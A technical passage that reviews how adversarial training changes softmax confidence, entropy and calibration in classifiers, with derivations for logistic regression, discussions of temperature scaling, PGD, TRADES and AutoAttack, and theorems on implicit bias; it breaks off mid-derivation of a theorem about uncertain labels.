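# How adversarial training affects softmax entropy and prediction confidence

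## Softmax confidence, entropy and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to increase the classifier's error as much as possible within a fixed limit, and the classifier learns from the altered version. Classifiers trained this way tend to be less confident than ordinarily trained ones, assigning less extreme probabilities to the possible classes, even on unaltered inputs.

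Robust models are usually less confident than conventionally trained ones, by an amount that depends on the data and the training recipe, but spreading probability across classes does not by itself make a model robust. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust image classifiers with conventionally trained counterparts and found that the robust ones were generally less confident on both clean and attacked images. Text classifiers can behave differently. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured a mean confidence on film reviews of 97.1% for an ordinary model and 97.6% for an adversarially trained one. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, studied networks with a hard cap on how fast the output can change with the input, and found that a tight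 cap made them underconfident and a loose one made them overconfident.

### Logits, probabilities and calibration

A classifier network ends in a list of raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and confidence is the probability of that class. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, depends on the probabilities of all $C$ classes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats and ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, and 6.91 nats for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

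Confidence and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but with more than two classes neither determines the other. If a ten-class prediction has confidence 0.6, its entropy is 0.67 nats when the remaining 0.4 falls on a single class and 1.55 nats when it is spread evenly over the other nine. Work on language models sometimes blurs the two terms. For example, *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a confidence score as one minus the ratio of entropy to its maximum. Here, confidence always means the largest softmax probability.

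Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Unlike entropy, it requires the label. A confident wrong answer has low entropy but high cross-entropy.

Calibration compares confidence with results. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

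$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The absolute value hides the direction of the error, which a signed version keeps. In the convention Chiron and colleagues follow, a positive result means overconfidence (confidence above accuracy) and a negative one means underconfidence.

### Temperature

Suppose a three-class model outputs the logits (4, 1, 0). Dividing them by a temperature $T > 0$ before applying the softmax changes the probabilities as follows.

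| Temperature | Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy if class 1 is true | Cross-entropy if class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997, 0.002, <0.001 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 0.543, 0.257, 0.200 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.36 |

At temperature 4 the entropy is close to its maximum of 1.10 nats, and the model still picks class 1. The choice of temperature matters because, as the last two columns show, a highly confident prediction receives a small penalty when it is right and a large one when it is wrong.

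That entropy always rises with temperature has a short proof, which rests on two identities that Mattei and Loureiro (2026) use in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. Write $\beta = 1/T$ and $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is the mean logit under the model's own probabilities, and the second is the variance of the logit. Since $H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$, differentiating gives

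$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z) \le 0$$

So entropy falls as $\beta$ grows, unless all the logits are equal, in which case it stays constant. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

Practitioners use temperature mostly to correct calibration. They choose the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out labelled data, then use it for later predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method popular by showing that tuning this single number often works better than more complex corrections. It is still a standard tool, and Chiron and colleagues define a network as needing no correction when its best temperature is exactly 1.

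An attack succeeds when a permitted change to the input changes the predicted class to a wrong one. Dividing the logits by $T$ leaves the predicted class the same for every input, so exactly the same attacks succeed. Changing $T$ can therefore set a classifier's average entropy to almost any value without changing its robustness. Chiron and colleagues express this in terms of the certified radius, a distance within which no attack can succeed. For their networks, the radius is the gap between the top two logits divided by $\sqrt{2}L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the logits can change. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides both the gap and $L$ by $T$, so the radius stays the same.

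Entropy rises as an input approaches the boundary between two classes, as *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out, so it gives some information about vulnerability within a single model. It is a much weaker guide when comparing models, because each has its own logit scale. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats that scale as a confounder and removes it with temperature scaling before comparing models.

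### The adversarial training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $L$ is the loss (normally cross-entropy), and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much any single pixel value can change. The inner problem is to attack the current network, and the outer problem is to train the network on the perturbed inputs.

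No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean input.
2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction increases the loss.
3. Where the total change now exceeds the budget, clip it back to the limit; then return to step 2.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven rounds with a step of 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for colour. Papers usually write this budget as 8/255. It lets each colour value shift by up to about 3% of its range, too little to change what a person sees in the picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

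Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%. By March 2021, the RobustBench leaderboard included a larger network, trained with extra data, that reached 92.2% accuracy on clean images and 66.6% under attack.

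TRADES, the best-known variant, makes the price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the loss into ordinary cross-entropy on the clean input and a penalty for any difference between the clean and the perturbed output. In the notation of Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, it reads

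$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\text{CE}\bigl(p(x), y\bigr) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{KL}\bigl(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$ measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and $\beta$ is now a weight rather than an inverse temperature. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising the weight from 1 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and lifted accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

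Adversarial training recipes also differ in whether they include clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues train only on perturbed inputs, while Jin and colleagues weight the clean and perturbed losses equally. These choices matter when comparing confidence across papers, because the term "adversarially trained" covers all of them.

### Measuring robustness when confidence varies

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and report the model's accuracy on the attacked inputs. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it too high.

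Temperature cannot change a model's true robust accuracy, but it can greatly change the measured figure. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches one, and when that probability is close enough to one, the gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective against the original model, but dividing the logits by a constant gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but a gradient-based search misses them.

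Their remedy was partly a new loss for the attack to maximise, the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Dividing every logit by $T$ cancels out of the fraction. AutoAttack, now the standard test, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a form of the DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and cut the claimed robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

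Raina and colleagues later showed that a text classifier can appear much more robust than it is. They changed only the temperature of an ordinary film-review classifier. Making it extremely confident raised its accuracy under one word-substitution attack from 17.8% to 54.4%, while lowering its confidence to almost exactly 50%, the minimum for two classes, raised that accuracy to 21.0%. Clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when they recalibrated the model before attacking it. Very high or very low confidence is therefore a reason to distrust a robustness figure.

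### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Training can raise entropy through explicit or implicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss that rewards the desired property. Entropy maximisation, which Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) tested in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, does this directly. Label smoothing does nearly the same by moving some of the target probability onto the other classes. Implicit regularisation arises as a side effect of the objective or the optimiser, without a dedicated loss term.

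*Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) adds a loss that pulls a model's probabilities towards those of a partner model. As a side effect, average entropy on the training data rises, even though the loss has no entropy term. Other side effects can raise confidence instead. Raina and colleagues found that normalising gradients during training, a detail of the optimiser, raised mean confidence on film reviews from 97.1% to nearly 100%.

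Any effect of adversarial training on entropy is implicit, because its loss is ordinary cross-entropy on adversarially perturbed inputs. TRADES adds an explicit penalty, but only for changes in the output within the perturbation budget. An output that stays the same throughout the budget incurs no penalty, whether it is 99% confident or uniform. Neither objective includes a calibration term, a gap that *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* takes as its starting point. If entropy rises under these objectives, the cause must be how the data and the network interact with them.

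### Two meanings of "overconfident"

In most of the calibration literature a model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues use the word for mean confidence on wrong predictions, which is a different quantity and which the rest of this text calls confidence on errors. A little algebra links the two:

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})$$

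where $o$ is confidence on errors and $u$ is the average shortfall from full confidence on correct predictions.

In an invented but plausible example, a standard model is right 95% of the time, with mean confidence 0.99 when right and 0.80 when wrong. Its overall mean confidence is 0.98, so it is overconfident by 0.03. A robust model is right 80% of the time, with mean confidence 0.65 when right and 0.40 when wrong. Its overall mean is 0.60, so it is underconfident by 0.20, but its mean confidence when wrong is half that of the standard model.

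So robust models can be both "significantly underconfident", as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call them, and less over-confident, as Grabinski and colleagues do. The two groups do disagree about calibration error, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found to be higher in robust models and Grabinski and colleagues found to be lower on average on CIFAR-10. Correcting underconfidence can also make a model more confident in its errors. A temperature below 1 would close the invented robust model's gap of 0.20, but it would also raise the model's confidence on errors.

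## Linear models: when worst-case training lowers confidence and when it does not

The inner problem of adversarial training has an exact solution for logistic regression, so the effect of adversarial training on confidence can be derived algebraically. For the linear classifiers analyzed below, adversarial training lowers confidence when labels conflict or when the perturbed versions of the two classes overlap. Otherwise, confidence tends to 1, as it does in ordinary training, and the adversarially trained classifier is more confident than the ordinarily trained one at equal training loss.

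### The exact worst case

Logistic regression with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$ computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and gives class $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. This is a two-class softmax with the score and zero as logits. The margin $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

Now let an attacker add a perturbation $\delta$ with every coordinate between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The margin becomes

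$$m + y\,w \cdot \delta = m + \sum_j y\,w_j \delta_j$$

Each term of the sum is at least $-\varepsilon |w_j|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. The attacker can choose the coordinates independently, so all the terms can reach their minimum at once. The lowest possible margin is therefore

$$m - \varepsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_j |w_j|$$

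and the loss that adversarial training minimises is the average of $\log\bigl(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\bigr)$. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the same argument gives $m - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives this result and uses it to explain why tiny changes to an input do so much damage. The loss of margin is a sum over coordinates, so it grows with the number of coordinates. For a 784-pixel image, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and a budget of 0.25 give a loss of 9.8, enough to overturn almost any prediction. The paper's logistic regression model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under an attack with that budget.

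The formula in their paper multiplies the penalty by the label, which would lower the loss for one class and raise it for the other. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) uses the symmetric version given here.

With more than two classes, the formula applies to each pair. A perturbation can shrink the logit gap between the true class $y$ and another class $k$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w_y - w_k\|_1$, where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are their weight vectors. A single perturbation can rarely reach this limit for every $k$ at once, so applying all the limits together usually overstates the worst case.

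### A penalty inside the loss

The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles L1 weight decay, an explicit regulariser that adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss for some constant $\lambda$. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed one difference: in adversarial training the penalty sits inside the logarithm, where it reduces the margin. Differentiating the loss with respect to $\|w\|_1$ while holding $m$ fixed gives the strength of the penalty on each example:

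$$\varepsilon\,(1 - \tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the probability of the true class on the attacked input. The strength is $\varepsilon/2$ when the attacked prediction is a coin toss and $\varepsilon/100$ when $\tilde p = 0.99$. Weight decay keeps the strength $\lambda$ throughout.

This is why the penalty can start to disappear once a model makes confident enough predictions, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. They added that this is not guaranteed, and that a model already underfitting its data will underfit more. As a further qualification, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* notes that with a medium budget, such as 0.25, the loss of a freshly initialised model stays in its nearly linear region for much of training, during which the penalty acts as if it were added to the cost.

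The gradient that fits the weights to the example contains the same factor $1 - \tilde p$, so it shrinks together with the adversarial penalty's gradient and their ratio stays the same. Weight decay lacks this factor, so it caps confidence in a way the adversarial penalty does not. For a single noise-free feature $x = \pm 1$ with matching label, the loss $\log(1+e^{-w}) + \lambda w$ is minimized where $\sigma(-w) = \lambda$, so confidence stops at exactly $1 - \lambda$.

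Adversarial training and L1 weight decay also behaved differently in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits by adversarially training a maxout network with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than $\varepsilon$, was too strong and left the network stuck at over 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but gave no regularisation benefit.

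### Conflicting labels

Suppose each input is a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, and the label agrees with its sign with probability $q = 0.9$. The score is $wx$. A fraction $q$ of examples then has margin $w$, and the rest, whose labels contradict the rule, have margin $-w$. The ordinary training loss is

$$L(w) = q \log(1 + e^{-w}) + (1-q)\log(1 + e^{w})$$

Its derivative simplifies to $\sigma(w) - q$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(w) = q$. That gives $w = \log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, a confidence of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. The classifier is also right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

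Adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon|w|$ from both margins. For $w \ge 0$ the loss becomes

$$L_\varepsilon(w) = q \log\bigl(1 + e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w}\bigr) + (1-q)\log\bigl(1 + e^{(1+\varepsilon)w}\bigr)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$q(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\bigl(-(1-\varepsilon)w\bigr) = (1-q)(1+\varepsilon)\,\sigma\bigl((1+\varepsilon)w\bigr)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this reduces to $3\,\sigma(-0.5w) = \sigma(1.5w)$. Both sides equal 0.920 at $w = 1.63$, so this is the optimal weight. On a clean input the confidence is $\sigma(1.63) = 0.84$ and the entropy is 0.45 nats.

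The derivative of $L_\varepsilon$ at $w = 0$, approached from above, is $(1 + \varepsilon - 2q)/2$. The loss is convex and rises as $w$ moves below 0, so the optimum is $w = 0$ whenever this derivative is nonnegative. This happens when $\varepsilon \geq 2q - 1 = 0.8$, and the classifier then outputs 50% for both classes.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Optimal weight | Clean confidence | Clean entropy (nats) |
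|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.09 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Clean accuracy is 90% in every row but the last, so the classifier becomes increasingly underconfident as the budget grows, by 0.06 at a budget of 0.5 and by 0.33 at 0.75. Its robustness does not change, because going from $w = 2.20$ to $w = 1.63$ only divides the logits by a temperature of 1.35. In this example, adversarial training only recalibrates the classifier for the worst case.

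The mislabelled tenth of the data causes the drop. To see this, multiply the weight by a factor $a$ and ask how fast each example's loss falls as $a$ rises from 1. An example with margin $m$ contributes

$$\frac{m}{1 + e^{m}}$$

which is positive for correctly classified examples and negative for the others. At $w = 2.20$ without an attack, the correctly labelled examples contribute $+0.198$ in total and the mislabelled ones $-0.198$, which cancel. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowers the two margins from 2.20 and $-2.20$ to 1.10 and $-3.30$. The contributions become $+0.247$ and $-0.318$, so the weight has to shrink. The pull from the correctly labelled examples increased, but the pull from the mislabelled ones increased more.

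The expression $m/(1+e^m)$ peaks at a margin of 1.28, where the true class has probability 0.78. Above that point, a slightly lower margin strengthens the pull towards larger logits. Below it, a lower margin weakens or reverses that pull. An attack can therefore increase or decrease the scale of the logits, depending on how many examples lie on each side of the peak.

Label noise lowers confidence here partly because the classifier is linear. A step function that gives the score 2.20 to every positive input and $-2.20$ to every negative one would be immune to any attack with a budget below 1. Its loss would stay at 0.33 and its confidence at 0.90, while the best linear score has an attacked loss of 0.58 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A linear model cannot represent this step function because, as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, such models cannot be constant near the training points and still give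 different points different outputs. A deep network can, in principle, although one whose output changes only slowly with its input would have the same limitation.

### Noise-free data

Now let every label agree with the sign of its input, so that $q = 1$, and keep the budget below 1. Every example has worst-case margin $(1-\varepsilon)w$, and the loss is

$$L_\varepsilon(w) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w}\bigr)$$

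This falls towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite $w$ minimizes it. Long enough training therefore drives the confidence towards 1, with or without an attack.

For a fair comparison, stop both kinds of training at the same value of their own loss. The two worst-case margins are then equal, so $(1-\varepsilon)\,w_{\text{adv}} = w_{\text{std}}$ and

$$w_{\text{adv}} = \frac{w_{\text{std}}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

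When both classifiers are trained to a loss of 0.1, the ordinary weight is 2.25 and the adversarially trained weight, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, is 4.50. On clean inputs, the ordinary classifier has a confidence of 0.905 and an entropy of 0.31 nats, while the adversarially trained one has a confidence of 0.989 and an entropy of 0.06 nats. Adversarial training measures its loss on harder inputs, so reaching the same loss takes a larger weight, which makes the probabilities on clean inputs more extreme.

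Comparing at equal training time gives a different answer early on. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the weight follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1 + e^{(1-\varepsilon)w}}$$

Starting from $w = 0$ and writing $u = (1-\varepsilon)w$, one can integrate this exactly:

$$u + e^{u} = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)^2\, t$$

For large $t$ the exponential dominates the left side, so $u \approx \log t + 2\log(1-\varepsilon)$ and

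$$w \approx \frac{\log t + 2\log(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The leading term is $\log t/(1-\varepsilon)$, compared with $\log t$ for ordinary training. The second term is negative and reflects a slower start, because at $w = 0$ the adversarial gradient is $1-\varepsilon$ times the ordinary gradient. The exact solution for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives these values.

| Time $t$ | Ordinary weight | Ordinary confidence | Adversarial weight | Adversarial confidence |
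|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 1.88 | 0.868 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 6.26 | 0.998 |
| 1000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 | 11.01 | 0.99998 |

The two weights cross at about $t = 17$, when both classifiers have a confidence of 0.94. An adversarially trained model can therefore be less confident than an ordinary one just because training stopped early, even on data where longer training would make it the more confident of the two.

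If the budget exceeds 1, the attacker can move inputs from either class past zero, so the perturbed classes overlap. Every nonzero weight then has a negative worst-case margin on all the data, and the optimum is again $w = 0$. This time a step function cannot separate the classes either, because the attacker can move inputs from both classes to the same point.

### From one feature to many

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this threshold for linearly separable training data, where some hyperplane puts every training point on the correct side. The critical budget is the largest possible distance between such a hyperplane and its nearest training point, measured in the same norm as the attack. In the one-feature example, that distance is 1.

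Below the critical budget, the adversarial loss has an infimum of zero and no finite minimiser. Above it, the loss has a unique finite minimiser, which is also the solution of ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the norm of the weights, whose strength depends on the budget. This minimiser keeps confidence below 1 at every input, whereas ordinary training on the same separable data would drive confidence to 1. So on separable data, adversarial training run to convergence lowers confidence only if the budget is large enough to make the perturbed classes inseparable.

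When the loss has no finite minimiser, the optimiser influences which of the many separating hyperplanes the classifier approaches. This is a form of implicit regularisation, which *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) also calls implicit bias. Theorems about implicit bias treat the direction of the weight vector, which fixes the decision boundary, separately from its norm, which fixes the scale of the logits.

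For a linear classifier without a bias term, write $w = \|w\|_2\, u$, with $u$ of length 1. Confidence at an input $x$ is then

$$\sigma\bigl(\|w\|_2 \cdot |u \cdot x|\bigr)$$

A theorem about direction determines only $u$. The norm acts as an inverse temperature, so direction results by themselves place no bound on confidence.

### Theorems for linear classifiers

Li and colleagues proved results of both kinds for budgets below the critical value. Their proofs use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, and they state that the analysis extends to the logistic loss, which behaves the same way at large margins.

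They found that when the attack's Euclidean length is limited, adversarial and ordinary training converge in direction to the same separating hyperplane, the one farthest in Euclidean distance from the nearest training point. When the attack is limited in another norm, such as by a per-coordinate budget, adversarial training converges in direction to the hyperplane with the largest Euclidean margin after the worst perturbation of every training point. This hyperplane can differ from the one ordinary training approaches.

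On the norm, their result for Euclidean attacks resembles the one-feature calculation. Let $\gamma$ be the largest Euclidean margin and $c$ the budget. After $t$ steps the norm is at least

$$\frac{1}{\gamma - c}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\eta\,(\gamma-c)^2\, t}{K \log^2 t}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $K$ depends on the dataset. The factor $\gamma - c$ plays the part of $1 - \varepsilon$: a larger budget slows the start, through the square inside the logarithm, and speeds up the later growth. By choosing the budget just below the margin, at a distance that shrinks with the planned number of steps $T$, Li and colleagues obtained a clean training loss that falls roughly as $e^{-\sqrt{T}}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ordinary gradient descent manages about $1/T$. Clean confidence on the training points approaches 1 correspondingly faster.

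They checked this on four points in the plane with a budget of 95% of the margin. Over 25,000 steps, the norm grew much faster and the clean loss fell much faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training, even though the adversarial run used a step size ten times smaller. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) concluded that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to find a large-margin boundary, while gradient-based adversarial training needs only polynomially many.

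The per-coordinate result of 2019 required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension of the input, far smaller than anything in practical use. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed that restriction for logistic regression. For any constant step size $\eta$, they proved that the component of the weights along the limiting direction after $t$ steps is at least

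$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\eta\gamma^2}{2}\,t\right)$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for the margin that remains after the worst perturbation. In the noise-free example $\gamma = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\eta t = 1000$ the bound gives 9.7, consistent with the 11.0 that the exact solution gives for small steps. The theorem also gives the rate at which the direction settles, proportional to $\log\log t/\log t$, and they found a dataset on which it is no faster.

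The adversarial loss tends to zero and the clean loss never exceeds it, so the probability of the true class tends to 1 on every training point. Because the weight norm grows without limit while the weight direction converges, confidence also tends to 1 on any new input off the limiting decision boundary, including inputs the classifier gets wrong.

How long this takes depends strongly on the data. Feng and Paudice proved that for any number of steps $T$ above a small minimum, there is a separable dataset on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. Their dataset is a single point with one large coordinate and very many coordinates smaller than the budget. The weights on the small coordinates keep crossing zero, and each of these weights adds to the L1 penalty. The high adversarial loss limits the probability of the true class under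 attack, but does not directly limit the confidence on the clean point.

Wang, Hu and Muthukumar (2025), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, obtained faster rates of margin maximisation for optimisers other than plain gradient descent. According to Feng and Paudice, this analysis does not cover per-coordinate attacks.

### Linear regression

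Linear regression predicts a number, so it has no softmax or confidence, but studying it helps separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the loss. If the prediction error on a clean input is $r$, an attack that changes each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in either direction, so the worst squared error is $(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2$.

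For noise-free data with $x = \pm 1$ and target $y = x$, the worst-case squared error is $(|1-w| + \varepsilon|w|)^2$. Its minimum is at $w = 1$ when $\varepsilon < 1$ and at $w = 0$ when $\varepsilon > 1$. The threshold is the same as in logistic regression, but below it the weight stays at 1 because the squared error also penalises predictions that are too large. The unlimited growth of the weight in logistic regression therefore comes from the cross-entropy, which always decreases as the margin grows.

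Results for linear regression with many features are consistent with this. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) connects adversarial training both to methods that shrink the weights and to minimum-norm interpolators, which fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) finds that adversarial training gives solutions similar to those of shrinkage methods in some settings, with the practical advantage that one can choose the perturbation budget without knowing how noisy the data are. These results concern the size of regression weights and do not imply that adversarial training shrinks a classifier's logits.

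### Deep networks

Lyu and Zhu extended the direction results to networks with several layers in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They proved that in a deep linear network, whose layers are matrices with no nonlinearity between them, the product of the matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution of the unperturbed dataset. For nonlinear networks they assumed homogeneity, meaning that multiplying every weight by a factor $a$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $a$. Networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms have this property.

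The nonlinear theorem covers training by gradient flow on examples from PGD and two simpler gradient attacks. In this setting, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on adversarial examples. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that it may not be an optimum of the margin problem. The survey also describes the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, such as the widely used ResNets, as poorly understood. Four years later, Feng and Paudice still limited their theorems on direction and norm to linear models.

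Confidence depends even less on the direction of the weights in a deep network than in a linear one. Doubling all the weights of a homogeneous three-layer network multiplies its logits by eight, which raises a two-class confidence of 0.73 to 0.9997 without changing any predictions. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves the corresponding theorem for ordinary training in terms of a normalised margin, which divides out this scale.

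Early experiments with small networks found effects on confidence in both directions. Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 9s and found that adversarial training reduced the loss on clean training images faster than ordinary training, although the advantage shrank as the hidden layer grew wider. A lower clean loss generally means more probability on the true class, as in the noise-free linear case. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut their maxout network's error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and lowered its average confidence on the misclassified examples from 97.6% to 81.4%.

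## General arguments: conflicting labels and limited sensitivity

Two arguments that adversarial training lowers confidence apply beyond linear classifiers. The first is based on inputs whose true label is uncertain, and the second on a limit to how fast the output can change with the input. Both describe real mechanisms, but neither proves that confidence must fall on standard image datasets, where the distance between classes is much larger than the attack budget.

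### A theorem about uncertain labels

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues give the first argument in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, a 2024 preprint that they revised in 2025. Take a two-class problem in which an input $x$ belongs to class A with probability $q$ and to class B otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that the classifier gives to A. Over many examples of this input, the average cross-entropy is

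$$-q \log \alpha - (1-q)\log(1-\alpha)$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = q$. This is their first lemma, a standard result. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training reproduces the true class probabilities.

Their second lemma adds an attacker. When the label is A, the attack lowers the probability of A from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \beta_A$. When the label is B, it lowers the probability of B from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\beta_B$. Ledda and colleagues replace both shifts with the larger of the two, $\beta$, which they call the attack strength. The loss becomes

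$$-q\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-q)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

They treat $\beta$ as a constant and set the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero:

$$\frac{q}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-q}{1-\alpha-\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = q - \beta(2q-1)$$

The theorem follows from the two lemmas. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

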